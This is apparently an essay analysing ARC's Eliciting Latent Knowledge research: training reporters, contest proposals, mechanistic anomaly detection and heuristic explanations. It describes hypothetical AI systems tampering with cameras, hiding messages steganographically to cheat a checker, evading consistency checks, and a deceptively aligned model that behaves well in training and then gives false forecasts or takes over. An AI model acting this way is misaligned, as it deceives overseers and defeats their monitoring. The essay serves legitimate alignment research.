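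Their main theorem is also a worst-case result. Suppose the people or programs that check answers make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training may then produce one that gives the checker's best guess instead of its own. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but such a strategy could still work most of the time.

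The goal and the standard are therefore separate ideas, but ARC had a practical reason to combine them. One clear failure is enough to reject a strategy in the worst case, so researchers can ignore doubtful cases. Measuring whether a model is honest 95% or 99% of the time would require deciding what to count, including cases where it is unclear what the model knows. The worst-case standard allowed ARC to work for so long without defining knowledge. If ARC dropped it, the goal would stay the same, but researchers would need a measure of knowledge much more urgently.

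### Whether a network has beliefs to report

This view assumes that a network has something like beliefs. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the direct translator's functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. If the functions don't exist, the model may have no honest answer to some questions.

A network could represent diamonds, rooms and theft without representing that this diamond has left this room, so finding its concepts is not enough to find out what it knows. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding AI systems requires finding their attitudes to whole claims, such as belief and its numerical counterpart, credence. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) defends the more basic claim that internal representations partly drive language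 models' behavior, which memorization and table look-up cannot fully explain.

There is also evidence from behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number representing the model's degree of belief could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked those answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, also found that larger models pass checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often.

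This makes "belief" a useful word for describing capable models, but a human simulator could pass the same test. If it always answered and bet based on what a viewer would think, a single number would predict its behavior very well. That number would describe the viewer's belief, and every answer could still omit the predictor's information about the diamond.

Conversely, inconsistent answers do not prove that a model has no beliefs. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with models about five well-established facts. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers claimed to be their friends and said that friends should trust each other. Newer models resisted longer, but the researchers still got them to give up or suspend such commitments. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the commitments were not core beliefs,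 but do not infer that the models lack internal representations of the facts. A model that outputs "Barcelona" while still internally representing Madrid as the capital would be an example of the problem ARC posed.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also looked inside the network in *Believe It or Not*. They gave a language model false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, by putting them in its instructions or by training it further on invented documents. Both methods got the model to use most of the false facts in related tasks. When the facts were only in its instructions, the model often abandoned them under challenge, and its internal representations of them differed from those of true statements. Training on documents usually had a deeper effect, though less so for blatant falsehoods. One model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems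 but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

It is hard to say whether that last model believed the false law. Belief in a network seems to come in degrees, and different tests for it can give conflicting results. This need not be a problem for narrow ELK, which needs only clear cases of belief, and the cake experiments suggest that some exist. It is unknown how many clear cases would remain in a model whose concepts differ greatly from ours, and the goal of narrow ELK is meaningless where there are none.

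If the core was getting a model to report what it knows, ARC could replace the reporter, stop using the builder-breaker game and even accept methods that sometimes fail, and it would still be working on ELK. But it would have to keep trying to get those reports. On this view, a later method would belong to a different agenda if it explained a network's behavior with mathematical precision but never let the vault's owner find out whether the diamond was still there.

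## The view that the core was a family of training strategies

A third view identifies the ELK agenda with strategies for training a reporter. Training a reporter is one way to get a model to report what it knows, and the only one ARC analyzed in detail in 2021. On this view, working on ELK means attaching a reporter to a predictor and looking for data or a penalty that makes training favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Protecting the diamond without a reporter would not count as work on ELK.

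The best textual evidence for this view is the 2021 report's remark about a "hard core", in which Christiano and colleagues treat ELK as a search for a loss function that prefers the direct translator. Holden Karnofsky read the report similarly. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he says much of it is about how the calculation involved in telling the truth differs from the one involved in inferring what an observer perceives, and how those differences could help in designing a reward for the truth.

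Christiano and colleagues withdrew the remark in their next sentence because they had made progress with some of their strategies. How much that matters depends on what the strategies were.

### Better data

Labels from a trusted operator were not enough, because a very thorough viewer could have worked them out too. The round with AI assistants was meant to fix this by giving the operator new knowledge for running the vault and writing the labels. A reporter that reasons only with what people knew beforehand would then give wrong answers in training.

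This strategy failed because the assistants have limited computation, and the predictor may know things they cannot discover within that limit. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible under the limit. This reporter would match every label but miss any tampering that depends on something the person doesn't understand. When ARC discusses the human simulator in later rounds, it means a simulator of a person with this much help.

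Imitative generalization, which ARC had considered before ELK, is meant to close the gap by using gradient descent to improve the human's own picture of the world:

1. Consider the changes people could make to how they model the world.
2. Train a model to predict what a person with AI assistance would forecast after adopting each change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with some preference for changes that people find probable.
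4. Have an operator adopt that change, run the vault and label the results.

The hope is that the search adds knowledge about things like transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. The counterexample is ontology mismatch. The model that forecasts best may not represent diamonds or robbers at all, or it may keep the words but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. The operator then has the problem from Christiano's atom story, where the forecasts are good but there is no way to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

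Christiano and colleagues did not think this was hopeless. They compared it to receiving the code for our universe from the aliens simulating it, along with a program that turns the code's output into video. Discovering that code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of it correspond to people and tables might take only a few, because people could watch the simulation run and the right match might be obvious once found. However, ARC wanted a description of how people would recognize the right match for any model. Without one, ARC could only search for a reporter that fit its labels, and that search might well return the human simulator.

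The Alignment Research Center came to doubt that data could be enough. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it told entrants that the loss probably needed a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behavior.

### Penalties on the reporter

Let *L(r)* be a reporter's error on the training questions and *R(r)* a penalty on some feature of the reporter. Training minimizes *L(r) + λR(r)*, where *λ* is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same error, so training selects whichever has the smaller penalty. ARC needed an *R* that is smaller for the direct translator no matter how the predictor works.

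An obvious approach is to penalize complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the size of both depends on people, and the size of the direct translator also depends on the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor tracks individual cells. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct translator must store the pattern of cells that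 makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator must store how people expect objects to move and collide, and ARC assumes that its size grows more slowly.

In an invented example, people recognize 100 kinds of object, each made of *n* cells. The direct translator needs 100*n* parameters, one for each cell of each kind of object, and the human simulator needs 20,000 + 1,000√*n*.

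| Cells per object | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 120,000 |

With small objects, the direct translator's penalty is a tenth of the human simulator's. The two penalties are equal at 400 cells. At 10,000 cells, the human simulator's penalty is about an eighth of the direct translator's, and a larger *λ* only pushes training more strongly toward the human simulator.

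The builder can try to make the penalty work by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A direct translator that recognizes only one kind of object needs *n* parameters instead of 100*n*. The human simulator shrinks much less, since answering even one question may require most of what people know. If it doesn't shrink at all, the break-even point rises from 400 cells to about a million. That would be a big improvement in practice, but the penalty would still fail for a large enough predictor.

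A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. The lookup might still be slow if the predictor has 10 trillion variables and most answers depend on many of them, but inference can be extremely hard, and the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work.

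The penalty fails if the training questions never require hard inference. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because the predictor may be unable to answer them either. For example, neither reporter could answer a question that required decrypting a message. ARC would have needed questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy for a model that knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that somebody would find such questions.

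ARC also considered where in the predictor's computation the reporter gets its information. The predictor produces the forecast video at the end, and a reporter that needs the video is suspect. The penalty therefore counts all the computation used to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. For example, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera, take the diamond, and be long gone when the picture rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the picture will rip.

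Unfortunately, what people will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will clearly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty rewards it.

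ARC considered a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with, because a direct translator should work with fewer predictors than a human simulator. The direct translator might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

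A human simulator can evade this by memorizing its own predictor. Before each answer, it checks one random part of the predictor and gives a nonsense answer if that part doesn't match what it memorized. Memorizing the predictor takes a lot of parameters unless the predictor has a short description. A model of physics could have one, because a few laws govern an enormous number of atoms. Such a model would also be big enough to defeat the complexity penalty. Christiano and colleagues did not consider the question completely settled, because a good predictor must also represent what the world initially contains, including people, and that has no short description.

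The last of ARC's penalties compares answers across many inputs. Suppose the SmartVault has a 1% chance of really stopping a robber and a 1% chance of faking the picture. Plans with an innocuous-looking feature *X*, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, corrupt the camera 49% of the time. People can see *X* but think it makes no difference, so for these plans they still expect the diamond to look safe 2% of the time. The predictor has learned the effect of *X* and gives a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe.

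The human simulator takes the video from the predictor and interprets it as people would. When the diamond looks safe, people consider a real defense and tampering with the picture equally likely, so given *X*, the simulator reports each 25% of the time. It reports both together only about 0.5% of the time, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two were unrelated, it would report both about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a real defense 1% of the time and both 0.5% of the time, about as expected for unrelated events. People could penalize the human simulator's odd correlation without understanding what *X* does.

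But a bad reporter could look for the same correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. It would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor many times. However, a model only slightly better than the human one might reveal enough of the errors. If the human model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹²*N*, running a model of size 2*N* takes very little compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

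### Why ARC took the remark back

None of these penalties works in every case, but several make it harder for a reporter to act as a human simulator. ARC thought that a bad reporter penalized for being slow might learn to use direct translation as one internal step, alongside shortcuts that sometimes mislead. People could then use imitative generalization to learn the translation and the shortcuts separately, and discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to force bad reporters into this form.

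ARC also hoped to make the direct translator smaller. A reporter for a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks would not have to store a full definition of diamond. It could store a few facts, for instance that diamond is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and search for a pattern of quarks that fits everything else people know about diamonds. It is hard to set up this search so that it doesn't find the human simulator, which also fits what people know. ARC was probably most excited about distinguishing the two reporters by why their answers are consistent, but this idea was still vague.

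Christiano and colleagues retracted their view of what makes ELK hard, but not their description of what they were looking for, and all of these ideas still involve choosing a reporter. The retraction therefore doesn't refute the third view, although a passing first impression is weak evidence for a claim about what ARC would never give up.

### The 2022 prize

ARC invited other people to propose strategies in a contest in January and February 2022. To win at least $5,000, an entry had to handle all of the counterexamples ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need to specify something new. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

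The rules listed nine features of the cases that a strategy had to survive, all based on ontology mismatch. For example, the direct translation can be arbitrarily complex even when the predictor has a short description. After tampering, there may be no further action that reveals anything wrong. Entrants could argue that some of these features are impossible or can't occur together.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains how some ideas that arrived before the contest could fail. One was to install extra sensors that the AI isn't asked to predict, and show their readings to the people who write the labels. But the AI may notice the sensors or guess where the owner put them, and the human simulator can then predict their readings too. Another was to spot hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering, since both may start with the same steps.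 ARC imagined an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code. Changing one of those actions would cause no tampering, so there would be no visible tampering to compare with the hidden kind.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

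Many entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the videos are the same, and proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible. ARC gave the best of these proposals honorable mentions.

The most common winning proposal was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI. For instance, the second AI might have to guess what is going on inside the predictor, and honest answers should help it more than random ones. The reporter could easily cheat through steganography, which here means hiding a message in the wording of an answer. Several entrants prevented this by allowing only short answers and checking that they were consistent. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide a message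 in its answers about things that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Excluding questions about the moon would not be enough, because whenever tampering is possible, observations also fail to settle many relevant facts.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous, so that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in its answers. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a false picture in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until the tenth attempt falls entirely between two frames of video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not"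 changes such a predictor only slightly but greatly changes what it represents, so the direct translator would be discontinuous as well.

Other winners wanted to limit what the reporter can see. Some penalized it for reading too many parts of the predictor, but predicting what people will believe may require reading fewer parts than determining the truth. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, proposed compressing the predictor's state until the reporter could still use it to answer questions but could no longer tell from it what a viewer would see. But the compression could itself simulate a person and keep only that person's conclusions. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether this is computationally feasible.

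Abram Demski's winning idea was to change the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerun the rest of the computation, and check whether the other answers still make sense. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter reads one spot in the predictor. A change there signals the reporter to describe what a person would believe if the changed answer were true.

Another group of winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that an honest reporter needs only a small update at each stage. This could fail when a predictor begins to use a second, very different way of forecasting. The honest reporter might then need a large addition all at once to translate the new part, while simulating a person for that part could require a smaller one.

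ARC was surprised by how many people arrived at ideas it had already considered. But ARC had asked for training strategies and had supplied the two reporters to tell apart, so the similar entries mostly show that people answered the question ARC asked. They are weak evidence that choosing a reporter was the core of ELK, even though many people understood it that way.

### What disappeared with the reporter

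ARC moved on from most of these strategies without giving up ELK. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano presented the new approach of November 2022 as a strategy for ELK. On its blog, ARC called the problem of formalizing heuristic arguments "currently central to our approach" to ELK. The individual strategies therefore look like part of the protective belt. Counterexamples, the relevant kind of pressure, had defeated many of them, and ARC had rejected the complexity penalty in the same report that introduced it.

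A defender of the third view can accept all this and point out that the reporter disappeared too. Every strategy in the 2021 report's main line of argument involved a reporter, as did every prize-winning family of proposals. The new plan was to find the normal reason why a diamond appears on camera and test whether that reason also applies to a new forecast. Neither step involves training anything to answer questions. The counterexamples had not forced ARC to abandon reporters altogether, since each one defeated a particular way of choosing a reporter. Christiano still expected that simply training a model to tell real safety from tampering would work in the toy versions of ELK he proposed.

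This is a real break, but ARC had never required work on ELK to involve a reporter. In a footnote to the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues describe their account of the builder–breaker game as slightly specialized to algorithms that try to learn a reporter, which suggests that other algorithms could count too. They also discuss finding a neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room and reading it directly, without training a reporter. They treat this as another approach to ELK with much the same difficulty. When a human concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the model, researchers need a way to tell which interpretation is correct. A complete set of checks for that could serve either as a loss function for a reporter or as a recipe for automated interpretability.

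However, the formal problem statement requires a model that answers questions in natural language. ARC could drop the separately trained reporter and still be trying to meet that requirement, but it would be harder to say that of a method that produced no answers.

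## Mechanistic anomaly detection and the case that the core was kept

ARC says it never stopped working on ELK. In an appendix to the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues described a strategy that had no clear counterexample but was too vague to test against one. Within a year, ARC was working almost entirely on this strategy. If this account is right, ARC changed its method when it dropped the reporter, but kept its agenda.

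### Reasons for consistency

The strategy starts from ordinary beliefs about the world, such as that an object usually falls when someone lets go of it. A reporter's answers should fit these beliefs, so if it answers that someone has let go of a cup, it should usually also answer that the cup fell. The direct translator and the human simulator can both pass this check, but for different reasons. A good predictor must contain some structure that leads it to predict that cups fall, and the direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose that structure. The human simulator instead searches for a story about the video that a person would find consistent.

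Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted training to select a reporter together with the reason its answers are consistent. They thought of a reason as a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs and check the answers, but there may be a much shorter one. If one neuron is active when the diamond will be in the room after ten minutes, and another is active when it will be there after eleven, a large weight connecting them would quickly explain why the model expects diamonds to stay where they are.

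ARC had three ideas for using such reasons. The first two were to favor simple reasons during training, and to favor reasons that depend on facts about the predictor and not on facts about the reporter. The third was to treat consistency as evidence for a hypothesis *H*, that the reporter correctly matches the parts of the predictor's model and the human's model that describe the same things. ARC would compare the probability of finding a given reason if *H* is true with the probability of finding it for a random reporter. If *H* starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the reason is 10,000 times as likely under *H*, the odds become about ten to one in favor of *H*. The human simulator should fail this test because it searches for consistent answers, so it would find them whether or not *H* were true.

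The 2021 report's appendix on narrow elicitation also used the reasons behind answers to judge which were wrong, as in the case of Bob, who says "Paris" because of a machine in his brain and not because of what he learned at school. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) November 2022 post, Christiano wrote that the new approach was quite similar to this part of the report, but that what had been an intuitive description of failure in 2021 was now the core of ARC's approach to ELK. ARC had started with simple options that didn't require solving any philosophical problems, but had since "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. This supports ARC's account better than a chain of papers would, because the new method is an attempt to make part of the original problem precise.

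### The normal reason

According to the post, the strategy of examining reasons was ARC's top candidate from the 2021 report, and ARC had shifted almost entirely to it. The one large difference is that in 2021 ARC wanted to explain why a reporter's answers are consistent, while in 2022 it wanted to explain why the predictor's forecasts are consistent, which doesn't require a reporter.

The method has two steps:

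1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. Find an explanation, *π*, of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond in them.
2. When a new plan leads to a forecast of a safe-looking diamond, test whether *π* explains that forecast too.

To forecast a safe-looking diamond, the predictor has to produce millions of pixels that agree across several cameras and stay nearly the same over time. ARC wanted to explain such a specific forecast in terms of the network's weights and inputs. Another explanation is that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality, where cameras do show such patterns. That explanation applies equally well to an accurate forecast of a faked picture.

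This explanation will differ between predictors. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. A more complex one might model light reflecting off atoms, in which case the diamond looks the same in every frame because its atoms hold a stable arrangement. ARC did not expect to prove that the second predictor's weights make objects persist in its model, but thought a weaker kind of explanation should be possible.

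Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but *π* no longer explains why. The atoms did not hold a stable arrangement, and the picture looks the same only because the fake reflects light the same way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that even an atom-for-atom copy would not help the robber. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. It may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If so, ARC could define "not stealing the diamond" as any action after which the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

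This method gives the owner a warning rather than an answer in words, and nobody has to find the predictor's concept of a diamond or translate it into human terms. Ontology mismatch was the main obstacle for the reporter, but it matters less here because *π* can be as hard for humans to understand as the predictor it describes.

Mark Xu, who worked on the method with Christiano, explained in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan how it differs from ordinary anomaly detection. A factory that can't define a bad widget can still measure its widgets and reject any that are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks at how a model produced its output. If a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, the detector should not give a warning, because the model is still adding in the same way. It should give one if an ordinary-looking input makes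 the model do something new inside.

### Allowing for several reasons

A real network probably has many reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond, and *π* has to include them all, including any bad ones. Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in the training situations, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability in some of them, and a good explanation of its forecasts will include that. Checking only whether *π* covers a new case would then miss some cases of tampering. ARC also can't remove the bad reasons by hand, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

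What ARC may know is that bad reasons are rare in the training data, if people prepared the data carefully. The Alignment Research Center uses this in its fuller algorithm:

1. Find an explanation *π* of why the predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond in the training data.
2. Choose a number *ε* larger than the share of this effect that bad reasons could account for.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning a part of *π* that keeps some mechanisms and ignores others. Call it plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the effect.
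4. For a new case *x*, calculate how much of the effect each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and take the smallest amount.

In the simplest case, the reasons never overlap and each has a share *p* of the effect. A set of reasons *S* is plausibly good if its shares add up to at least 1 − *ε*, and the result for the new case is

score(*x*) = the minimum, over all plausibly good *S*, of the share of the effect in *x* that *S* explains.

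A low score means the diamond might appear safe for a bad reason, so the SmartVault should not carry out the plan. Since one of the plausibly good sets contains exactly the good reasons, a high score means the good reasons explain the case too.

In an invented example, there are four reasons a diamond in a vault might look safe. With *ε* = 0.5%, a plausibly good set of reasons must cover at least 99.5% of the effect. The set can leave out tampering, because the other three reasons cover 99.6%, but not the broken drill, because the other three would cover only 99.4%.

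| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Score with *ε* = 0.5% | Score with *ε* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| A guard stops the thief | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| The thief's drill breaks | 0.6% | 1 | 0 |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

If 70% of the effect in a new case comes from the guard and 30% from tampering, the score with *ε* = 0.5% is 0.7.

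The last column shows a false alarm. Someone who isn't sure how rare tampering is might cautiously choose *ε* = 2%. A plausibly good set can then leave out the broken drill as well, so the algorithm rejects a plan in which the thief's drill really breaks and the diamond is safe. A smaller *ε* can fix this example, but only because the broken drill is more common than tampering. If the broken drill's share were 0.3%, any *ε* large enough to catch tampering would also make the algorithm reject the broken drill.

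In ARC's own, more extreme example of a false alarm, the diamond appears safe for a billion equally common, innocent reasons. If *ε* is one in a billion, each reason is as suspect as tampering. ARC considered such errors mild and manageable. People could prepare cleaner data to allow a smaller *ε*, or have the AI propose plans that keep the diamond safe for roughly the usual mix of reasons. ARC was more worried about false alarms when the AI defends the diamond in a way that never occurred in training.

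The algorithm also depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. ARC wanted selecting one to be something like choosing terms from a sum, with each mechanism either included or left out. If a sub-explanation could cover any arbitrary set of cases, there would always be one that covered nearly all the training data but not the case being tested, so every plan would look suspicious.

In the interview with Filan, Xu described the same test in terms of variance, which measures how much a model's output changes from one input to another. One searches for an explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the variance in training but fails on the new input. If such an explanation exists, the new input relies on a part of the model that was responsible for only 0.1% of the variance in training.

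### Extending the method to deceptive alignment

The same test might catch a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave. The Alignment Research Center imagines a video predictor that wants the world to contain more paperclips. In training, it forecasts accurately because it would not survive otherwise. Once in use, it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may be active both times. But in training, the model always decides to be honest, so its forecasts vary only with its beliefs. An explanation of its training behavior can treat that decision as a constant, and would then fail to account for the false forecasts.

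Filan suggested a case that looks harder, in which an AI plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Its reasoning on day 50 might seem no different from its reasoning on day 3. Xu answered that an explanation of why the AI behaved well in training has to include its check of the date. If training ended on day 40, part of the explanation is that the check always found a date before day 50. On day 50 this stops being true, so the detector can raise an alarm even though nobody knows what the AI is about to do.

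The weakness of this answer is that many harmless things are also constant in training. An AI trained before 2024 has never seen a date in 2024, and Xu acknowledges that the detector could flag far too much. Xu therefore divides the problem in two. In the easier half, the situations the AI meets in use come from the same source as its training data. People can list every mechanism that appears in, say, a million safe training cases and inspect any new one. False alarms should then occur in roughly one in a million cases, because a more common mechanism would probably be on the list already. If a new mechanism is harmless, people add it to the list; otherwise they retrain the AI.

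In the harder half, the world changes and the AI has to respond in ways that people may not understand. ELK requires solving the harder half, since the SmartVault is useful only if it can defend the diamond against new kinds of theft. Handling deceptive alignment might require solving only the easier half, if people can safely stop the AI and judge what it did. Xu thought solving only the easier half would help with at least some deceptive alignment, but would give a version of ELK that wasn't very useful.

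In 2022, ARC had a method designed for ELK that might work only for something else. ELK was still the priority, and the post recommends finding out whether the method can work for ELK before seeing how broadly it applies.

### What the plan required

ARC divided its theoretical work into three problems: formally defining what an explanation is, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations for real models. The first two each took up about a third of its research in late 2022. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an ARC post from around the same time, puts the third's likely share closer to 30% than 70%, even though it was the main technical risk. The post describes all three as parts of a plan for solving ELK "and maybe also deceptive alignment". But only the second directly concerns telling real safety from tampering. The other two would be just as necessary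 for explaining neural networks for a different purpose.

ARC considered whether this plan merely hides the whole alignment problem inside the task of finding explanations. Its main answer was that finding explanations would be a well-posed search problem once ARC had defined them and knew how to use them. The search might still be too hard, but it would have a clear goal, which ELK lacked.

The plan also works only if tampering is a different mechanism from real safety and a reasonably fast procedure can recognize the difference. ARC hoped that such a procedure exists for any two clearly different mechanisms. The hardest case it knew comes from Fermat's test for whether *n* is prime, which picks a smaller number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime. The exceptions include the Carmichael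 numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which pass for every *a* because of coincidences among their factors. Somebody who knew only Fermat's test and searched for a large prime with some rare extra property could easily end up with a Carmichael number. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this to searching for plans that look good on camera and ending up with tampering.

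Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians had none until the 1970s, and ARC saw no obvious way to derive one automatically from Fermat's test. ARC knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that cannot be distinguished efficiently. But it gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of its hope is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It kept looking for counterexamples, including exotic ones, because it wanted a solution that works in the worst case.

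If this hope is false, the 2021 strategies fail too. If no efficient procedure can recognize tampering, training can't produce a direct translator, even with perfect labels and a loss that strongly favors one. This is a good argument for continuity, because the new method openly relies on an assumption that was already implicit in the old strategies.

It is also a problem for the view that the core was getting a model to report what it knows. ARC concedes that a predictor in this situation in some sense doesn't know whether the cameras are showing the truth, and could not answer honestly. If reporting knowledge were the core, there would be nothing to elicit and the agenda would not apply. ARC wanted to prevent the failure anyway, "whatever you call it". It was worried about AI taking control by corrupting what people see, and the model's honesty mattered because it might prevent that.

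Ramana Kumar objected that the approach could never be wrong. He argued that a counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of a safe-looking diamond still applies, but that the usual explanation doesn't apply if the predictor knows this. He suspected that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had simply defined knowledge in terms of explanations and declared ELK solved. Christiano replied on ARC's post that every step of the plan could fail, including finding explanations and avoiding false alarms. He added that people could look for a model that intuitively knows about a difference no explanation captures or, to avoid the word "know", a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the cameras without any explanation revealing it.

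Christiano's reply works as long as those searches stay independent of the definition. In 2021 ARC left knowledge undefined and relied on clear examples, and it can still test a proposed definition against them. Kumar would be right if ARC used its theory of explanation to decide which examples count.

Xu thought the most likely outcome was that none of this would work. In the interview with Filan, Xu gave a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years. But if ARC was right about the basics, Xu expected the method to handle both deceptive alignment and ELK.

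### One of two targets

By October 2024, ELK was one of two central problems in ARC's research. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presents this work as a diagram with the broadest goal, designing AI that tries to do what its operators want, at the top. Below it are ELK and alignment robustness, which means that an AI keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those in its training. Deceptive alignment is the main example of a failure of robustness. ARC hoped to make progress on both problems with heuristic explanations, as it had come to call its formal explanations.

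Much of the diagram supports the claim of continuity. ARC still defined ELK as training an AI to report its beliefs honestly instead of predicting what a person would think. It still used the builder–breaker method, treated sensor tampering as a central challenge, and saw mechanistic anomaly detection as the most promising way to address that challenge. ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report, but it had already rejected many of them there.

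The diagram also shows that ELK had become a much smaller part of the work. Heuristic explanations lead to two tasks, distinguishing mechanisms and low probability estimation. Distinguishing mechanisms could help with either ELK or robustness, but low probability estimation leads only to robustness. Estimating low probabilities would let developers choose models for which nobody can find an explanation of why they would ever do something catastrophic. Several of ARC's newest publications were about robustness, including an experiment on rare outputs of language models. Even if ARC succeeded completely at estimating rare failures, that would not give the vault's owner a way to find out whether the diamond was there.

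ELK took on this smaller role because ARC had found a second use for the same theory, not because a counterexample had forced the change. ARC soon directed its work towards that use. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's shift towards outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output, and a later ARC overview presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights as one of ARC's best results. In Laudan's terms, ARC may still have accepted ELK as a goal while pursuing it less and less directly.

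In the November 2022 post, Christiano was more confident that explanation and ELK are connected than that anomaly detection would work. ARC already expected to stay interested in explanation even if anomaly detection proved unworkable. By Lakatos's test, that places anomaly detection in the protective belt and explanation closer to the core.

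## Heuristic arguments and the case that explanation became the core

Anomaly detection needs explanations that are weaker than proofs but still based on the network's structure. Mathematicians already use informal arguments of this kind. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked how a computer program could evaluate such arguments.

### Independence until an argument defeats it

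Their first example, which follows the mathematician Terence Tao, is counting twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime is very difficult. The presumption of independence is to multiply the two probabilities anyway, and to revise the estimate if someone finds a way in which the two events are related. Multiplying gives an estimate of about *N*/ln²*N* pairs up to *N*. For *N* = 1,000,000, ln *N* is about 13.8 and the estimate is about 5,240.

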